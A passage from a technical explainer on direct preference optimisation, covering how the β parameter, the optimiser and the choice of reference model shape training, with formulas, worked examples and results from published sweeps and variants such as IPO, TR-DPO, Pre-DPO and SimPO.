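| Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 22 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 220 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.10 |

### Optimiser, learning rate and training length

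At the first step the policy equals the reference, so every gradient weight is 0.5 and β scales the gradient without changing its direction. Kruzhilov confirmed this on Qwen3-4B, trained with LoRA on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, a smaller β thus means smaller first steps. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep a running average $\bar g$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\overline{g^2}$ of its square, and move the weight by

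$$-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. Multiplying every gradient by the same number multiplies the numerator and the square root equally, so the number cancels unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters. In Kruzhilov's runs the average gradient was about 0.008 times β, which suggests that a typical weight would feel $\epsilon$ only when β was near $10^{-6}$. Weights with smaller gradients would feel it earlier, and Kruzhilov did observe weakened training under AdamW at very small β. At ordinary values such as 0.1 and 0.01, the first Adam steps should be almost identical.

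With Adam, β acts mainly through the later decline of the gradient weights. If a run ends when typical margins are around 4, the weights are 0.40 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.01, and the two runs will produce much the same policy. A higher learning rate or more epochs might raise the margins to 22. At β = 0.1, pairs with that margin have a weight of only 0.10, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly dominate the updates, whereas at β = 0.01 all pairs still have almost equal weight. Adam can partly offset a slow decline that affects every pair alike, so the change in the pairs' relative weights probably matters more than the decrease in the total gradient.

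Kruzhilov's experiments with SGD show how far the outcome can depart from the idea that a lower β always allows more movement. At a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01, rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, and then fell again at smaller values, where the policy stayed close to the reference. A simple model accounts for this shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the margin, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls below a threshold $t$. This gradient starts at $\beta/2$, so if β is below $2t$ the pair never gets going. Otherwise it stops at

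$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t} - 1\right)$$

which is largest when β is about $4.6t$. The threshold depends on the learning rate, the noise and the length of the run, so the location of the peak is specific to the set-up.

This also explains why sources describe β in opposite ways. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* documentation for the TRL library says that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes larger values as enforcing stronger updates, and *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) associates them with overly aggressive updates. A larger β does produce a larger gradient at the start of training, but it also makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin. Adam mostly cancels the difference in initial gradient size, so Hugging Face's description is the better guide.

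Developers also cannot choose β by comparing losses, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 40 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 20 at β = 0.02. Two of Kruzhilov's runs used these values of β, with twice the learning rate for the smaller one. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by about 14 points. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses a sounder procedure, which trains models at several learning rates for each β, keeps the best run and plots its quality against its KL divergence.

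### Why beta does not cap the KL divergence

If one response wins every recorded comparison, the loss has no minimum at a finite margin, whatever the value of β. A larger β only makes the loss flatten at a smaller margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), whose parameter $\tau$ corresponds to β.

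*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* shows that the KL penalty has no effect when people always prefer a response $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives $y'$ zero probability. Small samples often make a preference look certain when it isn't. If 80% of people prefer $y$, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator's record is always unanimous.

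Conventional RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the reward model's scores differ by 3, for example, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 is 30. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

They trace the difficulty to how both methods value a preference probability $q$. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds $\log(q/(1-q))$, which grow without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. IPO maximises $q$ itself, averaged over competing responses, minus the KL penalty. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has a finite reward to balance.

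To train on recorded pairs, IPO treats a win as 1 and a loss as 0, divides by $\tau$ and fits the margin to the result by least squares. Each pair counts in both orders, so a single label contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(m - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + m^2\right] = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The loss for a pair is the squared difference between its margin and a target of $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, and training reduces any margin above it. If a pair has many labels and a fraction $p$ of them favour $y_w$, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table compares this margin with DPO's when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1.

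| Share of labels for the chosen response | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on toy problems with three or four possible responses. When one response beat both others in the data, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as $\tau$ increased. These experiments confirm the mathematics but involve no language models. A large network shares its weights among thousands of pairs and trains for a few epochs, so its margins stay finite. In that setting, the stopping time and the learning rate cause much of the restraint that people attribute to β.

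*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Log-ratios of −100 for the chosen response and −105 for the rejected one give a margin of 5 and zero loss at $\tau = 0.1$, although both responses have become vastly less likely than under the reference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that IPO adds its fixed target to whatever preference the reference already has. If the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability 2 lower than the rejected one, the policy still favours the rejected response at zero loss when the target is 1.

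### What happens as beta approaches zero

An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, for version 0.7.10 of TRL, tells users that "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0". This is true of the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty vanishes at β = 0. For the DPO loss it is misleading. When $\beta m$ is small,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) = \log 2 - \frac{\beta m}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 m^2}{8} - \dots$$

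so as β approaches zero, the whole loss approaches the constant $\log 2$ for every policy. At β = 0 the gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing. To obtain a useful limit, Kruzhilov subtracts $\log 2$ and divides by β, which leaves $-m/2$. The reference model's log-probabilities are still part of the margin, but only as a constant added to the loss. They no longer affect the gradient.

The β = 0 version of the objective rewards a larger margin without limit and gives every pair the same weight throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline had essentially this form, and its output degenerated into repeated words. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, the β = 0 version was less stable than any run with a positive β.

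Removing the reference from DPO differs from letting β approach zero. A reference-free loss deletes the reference's log-probabilities but keeps β positive, so a pair still loses weight once the policy itself clearly favours the chosen response. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimal policy still depends on the reference if two responses tie for the highest reward, because it divides its probability between them in the same proportion as the reference does.

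### Measured effects of beta

The most detailed sweep is in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). They applied DPO to two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, Tulu 2 and the Mistral model behind Zephyr. They trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for up to three epochs and chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with one of its own, using the version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. They also measured how often the policy itself gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on held-out pairs.

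| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: chosen more probable | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: chosen more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both models did best at a β well below 0.1, but the safe range was narrow. For Tulu 2, halving β from its best value of 0.02 lowered the score below that of the model before DPO, and halving it again produced degenerate text. The best β for Mistral harmed Tulu 2.

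The ranking figures fit the formula for the optimal policy, in which a smaller β reverses more of the reference's wrong rankings. At β = 0.1, both policies still favoured the rejected response in just over half the pairs. The implicit reward, which measures change from the reference, ranked 72% to 78% of pairs correctly across all the settings, so it hardly showed this effect of β. The policies ranked pairs most accurately at β = 0.005, but better ranking did not guarantee better text, as Mistral's score fell and Tulu 2 broke down at that setting.

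Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in the token probabilities. Smaller values of β produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, and the probability of the end-of-response token fell the most. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent these concentrated changes. The useful range of β also depends on the reference model. The best value rose to 1 when they used a stronger but compatible model as the reference.

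Later sweeps on chat data also found higher scores at lower β. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO scored 19.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 at β = 0.01, 8.7 at 0.1 and 6.6 at 0.8. In the online DPO runs of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an independent evaluator's peak rating of the policy rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, although the rise was not perfectly steady. Because the independent ratings rose too, the gains did not come only from exploiting the judge that supplied the training preferences.

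Two studies with LoRA found smaller effects over narrower ranges. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to use tools safely or helpfully. The results followed the same pattern at β = 0.05 and 0.1, with slightly larger changes at 0.05. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a variant of DPO that compares the two responses at every prefix. Between β = 0.5 and 1.5, its accuracy on school mathematics varied by 3.7 points for one model and by less than 1.5 points for the other three. Neither study covers the values near 0.01, where the chat models were most sensitive.

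When the preference data is noisy, a large β can work better than the small values otherwise preferred. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to create the pairs, and its judgements were often close to arbitrary. The policy solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1 and 13.56% in the best configuration, which had β = 5, though SFT did better than both. At β = 5, the predicted preference for a pair reaches 0.9 at a margin of only 0.44, which limits the damage a wrong label can do.

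The most common default for beta is still 0.1. TRL uses it, as did the original Zephyr and Tulu 2 models. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses it for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses it with LoRA. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which also uses LoRA, treats 0.01 as standard for its setting. For chat models trained on reasonably clean pairs, the sweeps support trying values between 0.01 and 0.05 as well as the default, and checking the generated text for signs of collapse.

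### Adjusting beta during training

A single β may suit some preference pairs better than others. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *β-DPO* with dialogue data from Anthropic, in which the two responses were often close in quality. They made a second dataset with a larger gap by replacing the rejected responses with output from a small SFT model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33% on the close pairs, but a higher β helped on the pairs with a large gap. They suggest that close pairs carry more information and justify larger updates, and that a low β leads to overfitting on pairs with a large gap.

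Their method, β-DPO, sets a new value for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, $\bar M$ is the batch's average difference in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses, $M_0$ is a running average of that difference, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\bar M$ 0.4 above $M_0$, β becomes 0.12. Batches that the policy already separates easily get a higher β and so lose influence sooner. The method also drops 20% of the pairs in each batch and tends to keep those whose reward difference is near the average. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the changing β alone and 57.1% with both the changing β and the filtering.

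Choosing β separately for each pair by the same rule worked badly. In a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% for the per-batch version and 16.8% for the per-pair version. Wu and colleagues found that the per-pair rule widened the spread of reward differences and so amplified outliers. *SP^2DPO* avoids this feedback by fixing each pair's β before training, based on a language model's analysis of the pair's content, so a safety violation can count differently from a matter of style.

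The DPO derivation permits a different β for each prompt, since the partition function still cancels. A β that changes from batch to batch no longer corresponds to one fixed KL-penalised objective, so it has to be justified by results, which are mixed. Wu and colleagues report that β-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 40.4 to 43.4. In the *LSC-DPO* comparison, β-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 10.8 to 8.7 when both started at 0.1, but lost by 16.6 to 19.2 at the better starting value of 0.01. *LSC-DPO*'s own adaptive method scored 22.7 at 0.01 and 15.2 at 0.8, so its main advantage may be that it tolerates a poor starting value.

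### Why length-normalised losses use larger values

Some variants of DPO divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$, to reduce the influence of length. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{a_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{a_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

TRL offers this as an option and credits the idea to SimPO, a related method with no reference model. The quantity in brackets is now a difference between per-token averages, so it is far smaller than the ordinary margin. If both responses have 200 tokens, a margin of 22 becomes 0.11. To keep the same loss, β must be 200 times larger, so 0.1 becomes 20 and 0.01 becomes 2. When the lengths differ, no single conversion is exact. With β = 2, the effective β is 0.02 for a 100-token response and 0.005 for a 400-token response.

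TRL keeps its default β of 0.1 when a user selects the normalised loss. For 200-token responses, this is equivalent to β = 0.0005 in the ordinary loss. A predicted preference of 0.9 would require an average log-ratio difference of 22 per token, which no usable policy could reach. The gradient weights would therefore stay close to 0.5 throughout training, and β would barely restrain the policy.

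## Which model should serve as the reference

In DPO, the reference model affects the gradient only through the weight of each pair. Let $g$ be a model's log-probability gap on a pair: the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the one it gives the rejected response. The margin is the policy's gap minus the reference's, so

$$m = g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{gradient weight} = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

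The weight is 0.5 when the two gaps are equal and falls to 0.1 once the policy's gap exceeds the reference's by $2.2/\beta$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that if the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A different reference changes both a pair's starting margin and the policy gap at which its weight becomes small. The table shows a pair for which the policy's gap is −2 before training, with β = 0.1.

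| Reference's gap | Starting margin | Starting weight | Policy's gap when the weight reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (copy of the policy) | 0 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 8 | −10 | 0.73 | 30 |
| −12 | 10 | 0.27 | 10 |

At β = 0.01, the last two starting weights would be 0.52 and 0.48, so the choice of reference matters much less early in training when β is small. The choice also changes the theoretical target, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The target is therefore an improved version of the reference, whichever model training starts from.

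### The SFT model

The reference is usually the SFT model from which training starts. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, this model also writes the responses that people compare, so the pairs cover text it is likely to produce. Developers who reuse a public dataset often can't obtain the model that wrote the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the chosen responses and use it as both starting point and reference, as they did in their dialogue experiment, where an unknown large model had written the responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, the pairs might consist of text the policy would hardly ever write, and training on them would provide little information about the text it does write.

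Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses does not teach a model to rank the pairs. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes ended up more probable. SFT teaches the style and subject matter that both responses share, so an SFT reference can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one on many pairs.

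### A stronger or different model

The SFT model is also the model developers want to improve, so staying close to it might limit the gains. Liu and colleagues, whose β sweep appears above, tested two stronger reference models with the same Mistral and Tulu 2 models. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral after DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
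|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tulu 2) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the policy. Mistral did best with a reference from its own family, even though that was not the strongest reference, and Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 ended up below its starting score, and at β = 0.1 and below it produced degenerate text. The pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on two policies and two references, and they offer no way to measure compatibility in advance. The policy and reference evidently don't need to share a token vocabulary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text differently. This works because the DPO loss needs only one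 log-probability per response from each model.

Both successful combinations worked best at β = 1, while the SFT reference worked best at 0.01 or 0.02. At β = 1, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 when the policy's gap is only 2.2 above the reference's. Training then mostly raises the policy's gaps to the reference's level and stops, which resembles copying the stronger model's rankings. The Mistral result fits this reading because the trained policy scored almost exactly the same as its reference. A developer who already has a stronger model of the same size may gain little by using it as the reference.

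DPO can also use several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies an objective with a separate KL penalty for each reference, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. It proves that these penalties are equivalent to a single penalty against a combined model whose probabilities are proportional to $\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}^{\alpha_i}$. The constant that normalizes these probabilities depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the DPO loss, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ becomes the weighted average of the references' gaps. For example, two equally weighted references with gaps of −4 and 6 act like one with a gap of 1. The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that combining references trains better models.

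### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), has two versions. The soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

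The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every $\tau$ steps. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 22 has a gradient weight of 0.10. Copying the weights resets the margin to zero and raises the gradient weight to 0.5, which gives the pair more influence on training again.

Gorbatovski and colleagues justify updating the reference model by the curvature of the loss. With respect to the margin $m$, the curvature is $\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is about 14 times smaller when $\beta m$ reaches 4 than at the start of training. They hypothesise that if training has begun to lower the probabilities of both responses by then, it can't easily reverse this, and that resetting the margin helps. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the training data, and both kinds of update reduced this.

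In theory, hard updates should have the same effect as lowering β. If each stage reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $k$ stages the original probabilities would be multiplied by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, the same as in a single run with β divided by $k$. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by varying β and plotting GPT-4's quality ratings against the KL divergence from the original SFT model. The methods were similar at low divergence, but as divergence grew, ordinary DPO began to deteriorate earlier and TR-DPO reached higher ratings. Since the ideal solutions are the same, the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

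The experiments on Llama 3 8B measured length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries. The "base" model had been through SFT on public chat data, and the "instruct" model was Meta's own.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
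| TR-DPO, soft ($\alpha$ = 0.8) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard ($\tau$ = 32) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The TR-DPO paper took its DPO scores from another team's paper, which makes the large gain on the base model less certain. But Yuan, Yu and colleagues later tuned and ran both methods themselves in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). TR-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models they tried, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

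The results on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters were weaker. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of 12 comparisons with ordinary DPO, each on 500 prompts, and lost more often than it won in the other four. The standard error of each difference is about 4 percentage points, and only two of the leads exceeded 8 points. The best update schedule also varied. Updating the reference every 512 steps worked better than every 64 on Pythia, while the Llama runs updated it every 32. With an interval of hundreds of steps, training on a small dataset may end before the first update.

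### A reference from an earlier round of training

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, also use a trained policy as the reference, but they then restart from the original model. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or another preference method.
2. Freeze the result and make it the reference.
3. Return to the SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the new reference.

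This partly reverses how DPO usually weights pairs. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of −2 under the SFT model. The first round raised one gap to 18 but lowered the other to −12, perhaps because that pair conflicted with the rest of the data. At β = 0.05, the second round begins with a weight of 0.73 on the first pair and 0.38 on the second, so training concentrates on pairs the model learned in the first round. Ordinary DPO would start both at 0.5 and then shift weight towards the pair it failed to learn.

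Pan and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, using either DPO or SimPO, which has no reference model, for the first round. The second round raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in all eight cases, by 1.1 to 5.0 points, with an average of 2.5. It raised the Arena-Hard score in seven cases, and the average gain over all eight was 2.6 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for AlpacaEval 2 scores, so the smallest gains on that benchmark could be noise.

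Because Pre-DPO doubles the training, the paper also tests ordinary DPO for two epochs. On the instruct version of Llama 3.2, DPO scored 36.3 after one epoch and 35.2 after two, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3, so extra training does not explain the gain there. On the base version, the difference between two-epoch DPO and Pre-DPO was smaller, 11.0 to 12.5.

The best β rose from between 0.005 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO to between 0.05 and 0.2 with the new reference. The example suggests why, since at β = 0.005 the two starting weights would be 0.52 and 0.49, and the first round's information would be almost lost. A comparison with the data split in half gave only weak evidence that the reference should have seen the same pairs. On one half, a reference trained on those pairs scored 13.9 and one trained on the other half scored 12.9, but on the second half the scores were 14.1 and 13.8.

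### Training without a reference

Dropping the reference model avoids computing its log-probabilities. It also saves memory, although LoRA already removes most of that memory use. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives another reason to drop it, which is that DPO trains the change in the policy's probabilities relative to the reference, while the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. *SimPO* reports that after DPO, the policy gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

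SimPO trains this average directly:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that this loss, unlike the DPO loss, uses no reference, divides each log-probability by the response's length and subtracts a constant target margin, $\gamma$. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60. The averages are −1.0 and −1.2. With β = 2.5 and $\gamma$ = 1, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the gradient weight is 0.62. The policy already ranks the pair correctly on average log-probability, but training continues because the lead is too small. The constant partly replaces the reference, but it sets the same target for every pair.

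SimPO has no KL penalty, but its measured divergence is still low, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to retain earlier training. In their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results, a Mistral SFT model scored 15.1 with DPO, 14.7 with ORPO and 21.5 with SimPO. Mistral Instruct scored 26.8, 24.5 and 32.1, respectively.

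ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, merges preference training with SFT. Let $P(y)$ be the exponential of a response's average token log-probability, which acts as a typical probability per token. The loss is

$$-\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and the second penalises the policy when the odds of the rejected response are too high. If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the first term is 0.69 and the second is 0.51 times $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.1 for Mistral, so the preference term adds only 0.05. The SFT term replaces the reference model by keeping the chosen responses probable. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage. One of their Mistral models scored 12.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0 for Zephyr-β,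 but the two models were trained with different recipes and data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They removed the reference from the DPO loss without adding length normalisation or a target margin, then retuned β. On Mistral, the score fell from 16.25 to 12.84 and the average response became about twice as long. The reference-free policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly (69.7% compared with 60.5%), so its worse text did not come from worse ranking. They also tried a reference that computed the probability of each response without conditioning on the prompt. The policy trained with it scored 13.63, which suggests that the reference should take account of the prompt.

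They also proved that the reference-free loss corresponds to an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone, as if the reference had given every sequence of tokens the same probability. Under this policy, fluent text is more likely than nonsense only if its reward is higher.

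Removing the reference thus probably doesn't explain SimPO's strength, and its other two changes probably matter more. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO when the pairs came from a public dataset, but DPO was slightly ahead when each model generated its own pairs. The two responses were closer in length in the self-generated pairs, which would leave length normalisation less to correct. This explanation is incomplete, however, because Meng and colleagues found that SimPO also won with self-generated responses.

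The missing penalty causes more trouble once a policy trains on its own new responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derived the core of SimPO from the entropy objective and then tested that objective in online RL. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where RL with a KL penalty worked well, every model with an entropy bonus over-optimised, meaning that its reward rose while its summaries got worse. At lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point with any bonus they tried. The smallest model improved at $10^{-7}$, but it did equally well with no bonus.

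Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of anything that pulls the policy back when it drifts. Suppose the policy drifts to a strange response, giving it a log-probability of −100 where the reference gives −300. A KL penalty subtracts 200β from the reward, which discourages the response. An entropy bonus (before any length normalisation) adds 100β, and it grows if the policy's probability for the response falls further. Offline SimPO avoids the worst of this because its training responses are fixed and its target margin is constant. Çağatan and Akgün also found that the reference's gaps stayed within a fairly narrow range when they trained a Pythia model with DPO, so a constant may be an adequate substitute there. They ran each configuration only once, on one task, so the surprising differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

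### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

The strongest argument against an ordinary reference comes from pairs where it gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call such a reference pessimistic. In their example, the reference's gap (the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) is −3, and training has raised the policy's gap to −1. With β = 1, the margin is 2, so the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, even though the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. They call this premature satisfaction.

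Better reference models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured the gaps of three Llama 3 8B models on UltraFeedback, and even the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs.

Their correction changes one line of the loss. It replaces the reference's gap with zero whenever that gap is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,g_\theta - \max(0,\, g_{\text{ref}})\,\big]\Big)$$

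Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss. On the others, the weight stays above 0.5 until the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. The size of the effect depends on β and on the gaps:

| Reference's gap | Policy's gap | β | Weight in DPO | Weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
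| −80 | −50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| −80 | −50 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

At the usual values of β, a gap of −3 hardly matters, but large gaps are common with long responses. If a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and both have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, the reference's gap is −80. This gap reflects length alone, and the correction then pushes the model to give the longer response a higher total probability than the shorter one. Meng and colleagues warn that training on total log-probabilities in this way can inflate the probability of long sequences. Yuan and colleagues chose not to normalise by length because the results were sensitive to the settings.

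The first test applied the correction alone to a Llama 3 8B SFT model, with all other settings the same as for DPO. The share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, the corrected model won 55.9% of the time. Training took about as long as with DPO.

The main reported result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from the full method, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO (not the same as Song and colleagues' HyPO). Besides the one-line change, it uses a SimPO-trained reference and subtracts a constant of 10 from the margin. On Llama 3, the full method raised the average of four AlpacaEval 2 scores by 8.9 points over DPO. The one-line change alone raised the average by 4.7 points, roughly half as much.

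*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) targets the same pairs by adding a penalty to the unchanged DPO loss. It penalizes the response that the reference model produces when it always picks the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

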